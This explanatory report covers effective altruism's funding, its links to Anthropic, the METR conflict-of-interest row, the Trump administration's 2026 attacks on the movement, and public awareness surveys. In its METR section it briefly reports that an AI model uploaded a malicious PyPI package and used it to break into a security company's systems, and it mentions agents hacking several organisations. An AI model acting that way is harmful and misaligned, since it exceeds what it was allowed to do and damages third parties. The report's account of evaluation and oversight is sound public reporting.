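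It's much harder to judge what a newsroom leaves out. A publication that depends on AI safety money might never hire a reporter who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and no disclosure would reveal that. Disclosures also tend to get dropped when a claim is repeated elsewhere. If a newspaper quotes a think tank that lists its donors on its own website, few of the newspaper's readers will know who funds it.

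People also move between these jobs. Dylan Matthews, who wrote an essay crediting AI safety people with being right a lot, left journalism for Coefficient Giving's fund for economic growth and housing. He had changed his mind about AI for reasons anyone can check, but readers should know who employs him.

Funders could help by publishing complete lists of their grants. Coefficient Giving publishes most of its grants, but by November its database still lacked its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution. Coefficient Giving had already announced the grant, so the omission looks like slow record-keeping rather than secrecy.

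### Moral cover for the rich

Some critics think the donors get more out of the movement than the recipients do. In 2022, The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* argued that effective altruists avoid any subject likely to offend billionaires. It reported finding five posts about economic inequality on the movement's forum and 205 about the welfare of wild animals. Gyauch-Lewis returned to the theme in the same magazine in 2026. In Fortune, Scharpf calls it moral laundering when a founder makes a fortune recklessly and then expects credit for promising to give it away. She notes that Anthropic, whose founders have made such a promise, devoted more than 90 pages of its share prospectus to warnings that AI could be catastrophic.

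Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) accepts that GiveWell does good but argues that the interests of billionaires have captured the movement's thinking. Defenders often point out that malaria nets work whoever pays for them, but that doesn't address this criticism.

The movement sometimes funds work that could cost its donors money. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round and wants laws that would slow Anthropic down. Moskovitz also invested in that round. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored a California bill that would have exposed AI companies to lawsuits. Since October 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have had a policy of not keeping a stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. By default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they don't profit from the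 policies they pay people to promote. The Against Malaria Foundation reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

Moskovitz and Tuna are also unlike donors who use charity to excuse hoarding, because they are giving away much more than they would need to if they only wanted a good reputation. Transformer's figures imply that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion in early 2026, and Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion this year, most of it probably from the couple.

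The critics have a stronger case on wealth, because the movement has spent very little on efforts to tax the rich or limit their political power. When Smith asked why Coefficient Giving doesn't do more to protect American democracy, Berger replied that it does spend money on this, but that other causes are more neglected. He could say the same about inequality, which political parties and trade unions already work on. That may well be correct, but the people who decide whether taxing the rich is a neglected cause work mainly for a billionaire.

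## How close is Anthropic to effective altruism?

The next large fortune to go to effective altruist causes will probably come from Anthropic. The company first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. The offering left each of its seven founders with more than $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. The founders have promised to give most of that away. Several of them have a long history with the movement, but the company's leaders say they aren't effective altruists.

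### Founders, staff and a marriage

Dario Amodei signed the 10% Pledge in 2010, when he was a graduate student. He was the 43rd person to do so, according to the Greek news site Madata. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls that when both were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes could do the most good (KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Two more founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have also signed the pledge. Ben Mann published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", Transformer reports.

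The Wall Street Journal counted at least 50 pledgers among Anthropic's staff, former staff and investors. They include Avital Balwit, who is Amodei's chief of staff, and Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles that Claude is meant to follow and used to be married to William MacAskill. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) adds the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Fifty people would be about 1% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, while only about one person in 700,000 worldwide has signed the pledge. It would be fairer to compare Anthropic with other AI companies, but nobody seems to have counted their pledgers.

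Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

Anthropic's closest link to effective altruism today is Holden Karnofsky, one of the people who did most to build the movement. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He also works at the company, where he helps decide what precautions it takes and led the rewriting of its safety policy in February 2026.

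### Early money and the oversight trust

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz backed Anthropic's first funding round. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX led the next, though its bankruptcy estate has sold those shares. In 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, represented the first-round investors on Anthropic's four-member board.

That year Anthropic also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders meant to keep the company to its mission. The trust holds a special class of shares that pay no dividends and can't be sold, but would eventually let it choose three of the company's five directors. Trustees receive modest pay and no ordinary shares, so they don't get richer when the company does. Anthropic's board and some other stakeholders picked the first five trustees, but the trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic's executives can't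 veto their choices.

Vox noted that the first trustees came disproportionately from one movement:

- Zach Robinson, who now leads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was running Effective Ventures.
- Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR was still a project.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a development charity that GiveWell has funded.
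- Jason Matheny had founded a Georgetown think tank, mostly with Open Philanthropy's money.

These ties differ a lot in how much they reveal about the company today.

| Tie | Strength | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's job and marriage | Strong | He doesn't run the company |
| Founders who signed the pledge or adopted the label | Strong | Amodei and Mann did so before Anthropic existed |
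| First trustees | Strong in 2023, weaker now | Matheny and Christiano had both left by mid-2024 |
| Pledgers on the staff | Moderate | A promise to give reveals little about someone's views on AI |
| Early investors | Moderate | Later investors put in vastly more |
| Conference attendance | Weak | Three of those who registered were recruiters |

### What Anthropic's leaders say

Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Curi and Caputo (2026) quote her in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, and also quote Askell as saying that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". They report that Dario Amodei has insisted in press interviews, including one with Vanity Fair, that he isn't a member of the movement. When their article appeared on September 24, 2026, a memo naming him as one of its builders was circulating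 in the White House.

There is some reason to believe these denials. When Amodei signed the pledge, it was a promise to fight poverty in developing countries. Giving What We Can didn't open it to other causes until 2014, so his signature isn't evidence that he shared the movement's later views on AI. He may also have changed his mind in the 16 years since he signed.

Many people who share the movement's fears are also angry with Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the pledge, quit in September over the dangers of AI. On the day the shares began trading, he stood outside the company's headquarters and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic is racing to build the technology that many members want to slow down, which would be hard to explain if it were simply the movement's company.

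But Anthropic's leaders also have strong reasons to play down the connection. FTX's collapse made the label embarrassing in 2022, and by 2026 it was a political liability for a company about to sell shares. Daniela Amodei's answer was also about terminology, and she didn't deny sharing the ideas. Her husband co-founded two of the organisations that put them into practice.

The denials are probably accurate about what the Amodeis call themselves, but they are misleading if they suggest that effective altruism had little to do with the company. The movement supplied early investors, a director, most of the first trustees and several founders' ideas about charity. Askell's remark is the hardest to check. In a company of 5,300 people, effective altruism could easily be absent from most meetings and still matter a great deal to the few who decide how safe a model has to be.

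### How much the founders have promised

All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic. In February 2026 investors valued the company at $380 billion. Forbes estimated that each founder held about 1.8% of it, or roughly $6.8 billion. That makes each pledge worth about $5.4 billion, and Transformer put the total at $37.8 billion.

The sum then tripled in nine months. In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) valued the founders' shares at about $99 billion in October. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, according to KSL. The shares closed at $91.88 on November 27.

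| Date | Value of Anthropic | Founders' shares | 80% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $47 billion | $38 billion |
| October 2026, at the last private price | $965 billion | $99 billion | $79 billion |
| November 19, at the offering price | $1.5 trillion | $140 billion | $112 billion |
| November 27, at the closing price | $1.65 trillion | $155 billion | $124 billion |

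Estimates of the founders' holdings differ slightly. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put them at nearly $150 billion at the offering price, which would make the pledge about $120 billion. The share price affects the pledge's paper value more than these differences do. It opened at $111.50 on the first day and had fallen below $83 by November 24, changing that value by tens of billions of dollars within a week.

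If the founders gave away $112 billion evenly over 20 years, they would give $5.6 billion a year, three times what the main AI safety funders together expected to give in 2026. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

The older 10% Pledge adds little to this. The Economist calculated that it commits the three founders who signed it to giving about $6 billion, which they could cover with part of the 80%.

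### What is binding

Very little of this money is legally committed. Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the 80% pledge is voluntary and revocable and has no timetable, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). The 10% Pledge isn't legally binding either. The founders can also keep the 80% pledge without any working charity receiving money soon, because they may give through private foundations or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction. The donor can't take the money back, but there is no deadline for passing it on.

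Money that people have already given is more secure, because employees who have put shares into a charitable account can't take them back if they later lose interest in charity. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares with more shares, and about half the staff take part. But most staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offering price, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that the fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. A private foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year and publish its tax returns, but Anthropic's fund has to do neither. Anthropic says it will report on what the fund does and won't use it for lobbying or political donations.

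Anthropic says the founders' pledge, the fund and the matching programme together make up about a fifth of its shares. Subtracting the first two leaves roughly 7% for the matching programme, or about $100 billion at the offering price. The staff's choices could therefore matter nearly as much as the founders'.

### Where the money may go

Nobody outside the company knows how the founders will divide the money. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press in May she expected Anthropic's success to bring more support for disease research and for sharing AI's benefits around the world. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that at least one founder will give to Trump Accounts, the government's savings programme for children, a cause few effective altruists would rank near the top.

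Employees' donations are more likely to follow effective altruism's usual priorities. Takvim reports that employees have invited charities to the San Francisco offices to discuss donations, and that animal welfare is among their main interests. Transformer expects newly rich employees to rely on advisers such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which already know the field.

Charities are preparing for the donations. GiveDirectly has built a supply chain for $15 handsets, because people need a phone to receive its cash transfers. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics at the non-profit SecureBio, pointed out in December 2025 that if a lot of money is about to arrive, small donors do more good by giving before it comes. He also doesn't expect a repeat of FTX's clawbacks, because the employees earned their shares legitimately and nobody could demand past donations back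 even if AI shares crashed. A crash would still shrink the future donations that charities are planning for.

### Who might hesitate to criticise Anthropic

A charity can have a conflict of interest before it receives any of this money, because hoping for a grant from Anthropic's staff next spring gives it a reason not to attack the company this winter. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that they tend to move their programmes "toward where the money is". Groups that want to stop AI development, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are unlikely to get much whatever they do. The pressure is greater on moderate groups, whose criticism Anthropic might listen to.

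Researchers inside Anthropic have a more direct conflict of interest. Someone who holds $10 million in shares and finds a flaw serious enough to cut the share price by 10% would lose $1 million by reporting it. Many of them surely would report it, and some joined Anthropic because they worry about such flaws. But outsiders can't know which doubts researchers decided weren't worth raising.

Anthropic's February safety policy recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky acknowledged a difficulty with this, writing that many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become "a major source of donations" for the non-profits best placed to do the reviews.

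### The dispute over METR

This difficulty became a public row in September 2026. Anthropic had just asked METR to investigate four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In the one that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code for the programming language Python. Fifteen outside parties installed the package, and the model used it to get into a real security company's systems. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. According to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), Anthropic also offered more time if METR wanted it.

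On September 14 Bass (2026), who writes on Substack, called for Congress to investigate. His post had nearly 5 million views when Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered it. The argument goes like this:

1. Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures. They were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, which made them most of the foundation's wealth.
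2. Good Ventures pays for most of the network of organisations around METR, including some that fund METR.
3. If Anthropic failed, many of METR's funders would fail too, so METR can't afford to harm it.

From this, Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

The first step is broadly right. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit, but that addresses a different criticism. Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation. Good Ventures' latest tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets. If its other investments kept their value, the Anthropic shares would have made up a little under half of its wealth in September and could have made up more than half at the offering price.

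The second step is weaker. METR doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its donors, but Moskovitz's money can reach it through grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. That fund's money now comes from Moskovitz as well as Tallinn, another investor in Anthropic. Other supporters, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, were giving long before Anthropic existed and would continue without it. METR's public list doesn't include amounts, so an outsider can't work out how much of its budget depends on people who own Anthropic shares.

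The conclusion is false if taken literally, because METR takes free computing from AI companies but no money. METR had also criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports in May, which counts against the idea that it can't risk upsetting the company.

The Blaze concentrated on personal ties, such as the fact that Christiano once shared a house with Amodei. It could have made a stronger point by noting that Christiano was a trustee of Anthropic in 2023, while METR was still part of his organisation. That overlap shows how few people the field had to draw on, but it has little bearing on an investigation in 2026, because METR became independent in December 2023 and Christiano left the trust the following spring.

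### How METR protects its independence

METR's ban on donations from employees of the leading AI companies also covers gifts made at their direction. The ban is stricter than METR's earlier rule. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove.

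The ban will be harder to apply once the staff can sell their shares. Longview runs pooled funds that support METR and is also one of the advisers likely to receive Anthropic employees' money. An employee who gave to Longview without mentioning METR wouldn't be directing money to METR, but the gift could still free up other money for it. METR could close this gap by asking pooled funds to keep such donations separate.

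Other ways of paying for evaluations have problems too. Apollo Research generally charges companies the market price for testing their models, as financial auditors do. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. But an evaluator that charges the companies it tests still depends on them for repeat business.

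A METR report published on November 5 exposed a more immediate problem than Moskovitz's shares. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because AI was helping with the research. This was awkward for Amodei, who had called for a slowdown in September, but good news for anyone thinking of buying Anthropic's shares two weeks later, so it is poor evidence of whether METR favours Anthropic.

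Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from that report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the company had removed most of the evidence it considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He admitted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and said the details could have helped rivals go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR could have been independent despite the redactions, but readers had to trust its judgement because they couldn't check it. The six METR researchers who began working inside Anthropic in October have better terms.

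METR's investigation of the four incidents is a separate matter. Its first eight weeks ended in early November, but METR had published no findings about the incidents by November 23, four days after Anthropic's shares went on sale.

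## Why did the Trump administration attack it in 2026?

In September 2026, several of the most powerful people in AI called for its development to slow down. President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, and within a day or two his officials were attacking effective altruism by name. Their accusations were years old, and some were partly true.

### Earlier charges

The best known was Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon warned that the fellows might push other worries about AI off the agenda and help leading AI companies with ties to the network. The Horizon Institute, which runs one of these fellowships, got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and another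 $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Fortune (2023) called this influence covert, which is an overstatement because the funder publishes most of its grants. But it is fair to worry when a private donor with strong views on a subject funds the salaries of people who advise Congress on it. This funding doesn't show that anyone told the fellows what to advise, and Horizon says it doesn't direct them.

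In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI and crypto czar, argued that Americans distrusted AI because of a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, as Roytburg (2025) reported. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI and traced much of their money to a few donors.

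Sacks's claim about the money is fairly accurate. Most philanthropic funding for AI safety passes through Coefficient Giving, and a total of $1 billion over several years is believable. But most of Coefficient Giving's share went to technical research, security and training, which do little to change public opinion. Sacks had no good evidence that this spending created public distrust, which can also come from fears about jobs or privacy.

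The industry had campaigns of its own. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link several anonymous accounts that mocked AI's critics, including one called "Doomers are dumb", to a political fund with ties to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The government began using effective altruism as an insult in February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as it explained in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). On February 27, in a post reproduced in *Department of War*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism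 and mocked its "defective altruism".

Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump announced a government-wide ban on its tools, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex". Forlini quotes Hegseth's post alongside others from September, so readers could easily mistake it for part of the later campaign.

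### Two weeks in September

Jacob Coxon announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic (MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt" (Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*). His post eventually had more than 170 million views.

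Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% over the next decade.

Within days Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a slowdown. In July, Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had already signed a statement that society might need the option of buying time, as Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* describes.

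Then chip stocks fell. On Monday, September 14, Trump began posting about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, which he said pleased only China, according to Futrelle's *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (2026). The same day he told Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over". In another post, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

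By Tuesday a Defense Department account had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" with a photograph of Trump raising his fist. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). On September 17, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an official campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Two days later Trump promised not to hinder the industry and announced an "AI Force", but did not make clear what it would do.

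### The memo

The following week a memo attacking effective altruism began circulating inside the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that it was written by a Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House. AFP has since called it a White House memo, and Singer's newsletter called it an internal one. Both descriptions make it sound more official than it was, though the adviser did write it with Trump in mind.

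The adviser made six main claims:

- **Effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline".** This is partly true. The movement paid for many of the programmes through which people enter AI safety, and Coxon had signed the 10% Pledge. But Yudkowsky was warning about AI before the movement existed, and Altman is hardly its creature, since two directors with ties to it helped fire him.
- **It puts "foreigners over citizens".** Singer's principle counts them equally. In practice, GiveWell sends its money to poor countries because it saves more lives there. Someone who thinks Americans should help other Americans first has a real disagreement with the movement.
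- **It puts "shrimp over families".** This is a wild exaggeration. Animals of every kind got less than a quarter of Coefficient Giving's money in 2025, and its main donors stopped funding work on shrimp in 2024.
- **It puts hypothetical future people over the living.** Some longtermists do argue that the future matters more. But members surveyed in 2024 wanted to spend slightly more on helping people in the near term than on longtermist causes, and AI could also kill people who are alive now.
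- **It puts "possible machine minds over Americans".** Some effective altruists study whether AI systems could be conscious, but that is a long way from ranking them above people. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation stopped funding this work in 2024 as well.
- **Dario Amodei "built" the network.** He signed the pledge early and advised Open Philanthropy, but he founded none of the movement's main organisations. The memo is on firmer ground about his family, since his brother-in-law Karnofsky co-founded two of them.

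The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, without directly tying any of them to Amodei. The adviser mentioned Bankman-Fried too, but none of this bears on whether AI is dangerous.

### The DataRepublican map

Jennica Pounds, who has about a million followers on X as DataRepublican, also released a map of the movement's network. She called it her biggest project yet and said it grew out of Coxon's post and Kevin Bass's claims about who funds METR.

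Pounds was apparently on the Pentagon's staff while she built the map, though nobody has shown that the Pentagon asked her to make it. The Pentagon confirmed that she had started work there in July as a special government employee, according to The UnPopulist's *Hegseth’s Pentagon Secretly Employed a MAGA Influencer Who Was Attacking His Critics*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Dark Warning About MAGA Election Hopes* reports that she announced her resignation on October 2.

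Her earlier map of the Democratic Socialists of America carried a disclaimer, quoted in The New Republic's *Pentagon Refuses to Identify Staffer Tracking Democratic Socialists*, that some of its links were "analytical interpretations, not statements of fact". Any map like this has the same problem, since a line between two names might stand for a large grant, an old job or somebody's guess about shared beliefs.

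Pounds set out her case in an essay the night before she released the map of effective altruism. She gets some of the philosophy right, since effective altruists tend to think that distance doesn't change how much a life matters, and many think the same about time. She also admits that religious effective altruists exist, though she thinks the movement sidelines theology.

DataRepublican's best-known example misreads Rethink Priorities' estimates. She writes that 32 shrimp have the same moral weight as one human in the group's framework. That number is 1 divided by the group's middle estimate of a shrimp's welfare range, which doesn't measure the value of a life. A farmed shrimp also lives for months and a person for decades, so eating 32 shrimp would be far less bad than killing a person even if the middle estimate is right. She does acknowledge that Rethink Priorities denies setting absolute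 worth.

She also argues that effective altruists can justify almost anything by showing that the chance of extinction isn't zero. Most don't reason this way, since they also ask how much a given sum would reduce the risk. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% isn't a tiny chance either. Her objection is stronger against longtermists who multiply very small probabilities by enormous future populations.

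Pounds uses the same kind of reasoning. She thinks conservatives would not allow research on dangerous viruses if it carried a 1% risk of killing 10 million people, even if it had a 70% chance of preventing the next swine flu. By her figures, that risk amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. Since she weighs unlikely disasters too, she can only dispute how likely effective altruists think this one is.

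It is reasonable to dispute that. Pounds says nobody can calculate the value of future events, and that past predictions of catastrophe never came true. The movement's AI forecasts have missed by years, so she has a point about overconfidence. But we can't know that the risk is negligible if we can't calculate it.

Her claim that effective altruists often accept coercion and want centralised world power is less well supported. Bankman-Fried is evidence for the first part, but MacAskill and Ord had warned readers against such behaviour. The second part has some basis, because Bostrom has argued that some dangerous technologies might require much stronger global government. Altman and Amodei supported something much milder at the UN Security Council in September. According to Yáñez-Richards, they said no country or company could manage AI's risks alone and backed international safeguards.

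### Shared money is not the same as coordination

A list of grants can prove that groups share a donor, but not that they coordinate by agreeing on what to say or do. Proving coordination requires evidence such as messages, joint plans or an agreed timetable.

Some coordination certainly happened. The July statement on pacing AI was a joint effort, and safety groups had worked together on California's AI law. Most political causes involve this kind of coordination. Groups with the same main funder can also sound alike without coordinating.

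But the organisations and people on the safety side often work against each other. METR has criticised Anthropic, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of protecting it. Coxon's warning attacked Anthropic two months before the company sold shares to the public, so it seems unlikely that Anthropic's friends planned it as the start of a secret campaign.

Trump went further and wrote that the people who warn about AI destroying the world are the same people who say data centers are bad for neighbourhoods. Many opponents of data centers mainly care about electricity bills, noise and water, and some have different backers. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) describes how two House Republican chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authorities on September 22 to investigate groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire based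 in Shanghai. The chairmen say his network moved $278 million into American advocacy groups. The network is socialist and has no connection to Moskovitz or effective altruism.

The same article describes real Chinese influence operations. OpenAI banned two groups of accounts that probably came from China, one of which wrote posts attacking American data centers. OpenAI said the accounts exploited existing local disputes, and it did not treat ordinary opponents as foreign agents.

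### Why the administration did it

Officials cited rivalry with China as the reason. They argue that if America slows down, China will take the lead. Many people sincerely believe this, including some who take AI's dangers seriously. But Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown, which could have bound China as well. His refusal suggests that he had other reasons, though it doesn't prove the China argument was an excuse, because compliance with such a deal would be hard to verify.

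One reason was probably the stock market. Futrelle notes that Trump began attacking AI's critics just after Amodei's essay sent chip stocks down, and AI spending was holding up much of the economy. The timing fits very well, but the evidence is circumstantial because the essay was also the biggest AI news of the week, and Trump might have responded to it anyway.

Unlike the other two explanations, the quarrel with Anthropic accounts for why officials picked on effective altruism, a movement most Americans had never heard of. Hegseth had used the label as an insult nearly seven months earlier, and Michael took part in both fights. A source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation". White House officials had already advised against letting him meet Trump because he was "a little too weird". Officials could use the label to turn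 a debate about AI into one about a strange group of Californians.

The midterm elections of November 3 gave the administration another reason. Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy opponent, and prominent Democrats had shared Coxon's warning. But data centers were unpopular, so defending the industry seemed a poor way to win votes. Donations may explain more. Republican campaign groups took more than $600 million from technology donors, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Kelley's *Weekly Grounding #163*. The same report says White House allies had spent the previous year blocking AI safety laws in Republican states, so the administration's opposition to regulation predated Amodei's essay.

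The market and the elections may explain why the attack came in September, while the feud with Anthropic best explains its target.

### Critics outside the administration

Many people who dislike Trump agree with him about effective altruists. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that their beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous" and that their statements about AI safety are "bullshit". The donor has money at stake, as do Anthropic's leaders. Huang and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, have been promoting a more cheerful message about AI, mostly to win over a public that has turned against it.

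Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, compared the AI safety movement to Marxism-Leninism. He argued that both claim special knowledge, whether of the course of history or of humanity's chances of survival, and that both conclude a small enlightened group must restrict everyone else for their own good.

Sankar is right that most people can't check an expert's estimate of extinction risk, and that this gives the experts power. But every safety rule relies on experts to some extent, including those for aircraft and medicines. The leaders of a few AI companies are also making decisions for everyone else, and voters didn't choose them either.

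The left has almost the opposite complaint. Breitbart describes effective altruism as a project of far-left billionaires. Futrelle, writing in The Nation, doubts that far-left billionaires exist and thinks the movement's excesses are much worse than its warnings about AI. Gyauch-Lewis sees the movement as an ideology for oligarchs. Both sides agree that a small, very rich group has too much influence.

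### How the movement replied

Singer published his main reply in his newsletter on October 20. He answered the shrimp line by citing the lives that donors have saved, and contrasted them with the deaths that American aid cuts have probably caused. He also argued that effective altruists had been right about AI, because they had warned a decade ago that it might not do what people wanted, and AI agents had now hacked several organisations. He said he was not an AI doomer and thought AI could go well.

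Singer answered the memo's insults better than its suspicions. He didn't address how few donors pay for AI safety, or the ties between Anthropic and the people who evaluate it. He also wrote approvingly that effective altruists had inspired leaders at AI companies to call for a slower pace (Jamil), which Sacks could quote as an admission.

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory, telling AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that it should explain them better. He saw the attention as a chance to open up, and insisted that effective altruism is about more than AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it's good that the movement has no leader, although it means "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

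It also means that nobody can answer for the whole network. That is awkward when the accusation is that someone is secretly running it.

### What had changed by December

The attacks don't seem to have done the movement much immediate harm. It held a large conference in New York in mid-October, and Robinson and Hoeijmakers described the movement as growing. Anthropic's share sale went ahead at a very high valuation. The attacks may do slower, less visible damage, for instance if conservatives avoid working on AI safety because they think it belongs to their opponents. Forlini reports fears that the attacks could break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules.

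Government policy was less hostile to the movement than the memes were. The White House endorsed outside testing of AI models through a document that six AI companies signed around the end of September. People from the movement had helped establish this practice.

In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that candidates who favour AI and data center rules won all six races in which a political fund spent money to support them. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Center, which campaigns for AI regulation, admits that more of them cited corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement. Trump was also very unpopular by then, so the election result is poor evidence of what voters thought about AI, let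 alone about effective altruism.

Voters were clearer about data centers. They backed restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 local and state measures with complete counts. These votes do little for AI safety, because companies can build elsewhere and improve their models without new data centers. The newly elected officials who support stronger measures, like a pause, are mainly progressives such as Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan.

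## What does the general public think of it?

Very few Americans know what effective altruism is, and most of those who do seem to like it. But the best surveys date from before the Trump administration's attacks on the movement, and hardly any respondents had heard of it.

Nearly all the detailed data comes from Rethink Priorities, which is part of the movement. It also runs the survey of members, and it based its awareness questions on earlier work with the Centre for Effective Altruism. It uses its reports to look for groups the movement could recruit from, so it would probably welcome good news. But its estimates of public awareness have been much lower than an outside pollster's.

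### Who has really heard of it?

People often say they have heard of something when they haven't, perhaps because they don't want to look uninformed. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes how researchers tried to get around this in April 2022, in a survey of 6,130 American adults:

1. Respondents picked the terms they had heard of from a long list. It included 19 unrelated terms, so that nobody could guess what the survey was about.
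2. Anyone who picked "effective altruism" said how well they understood it and explained it in their own words.
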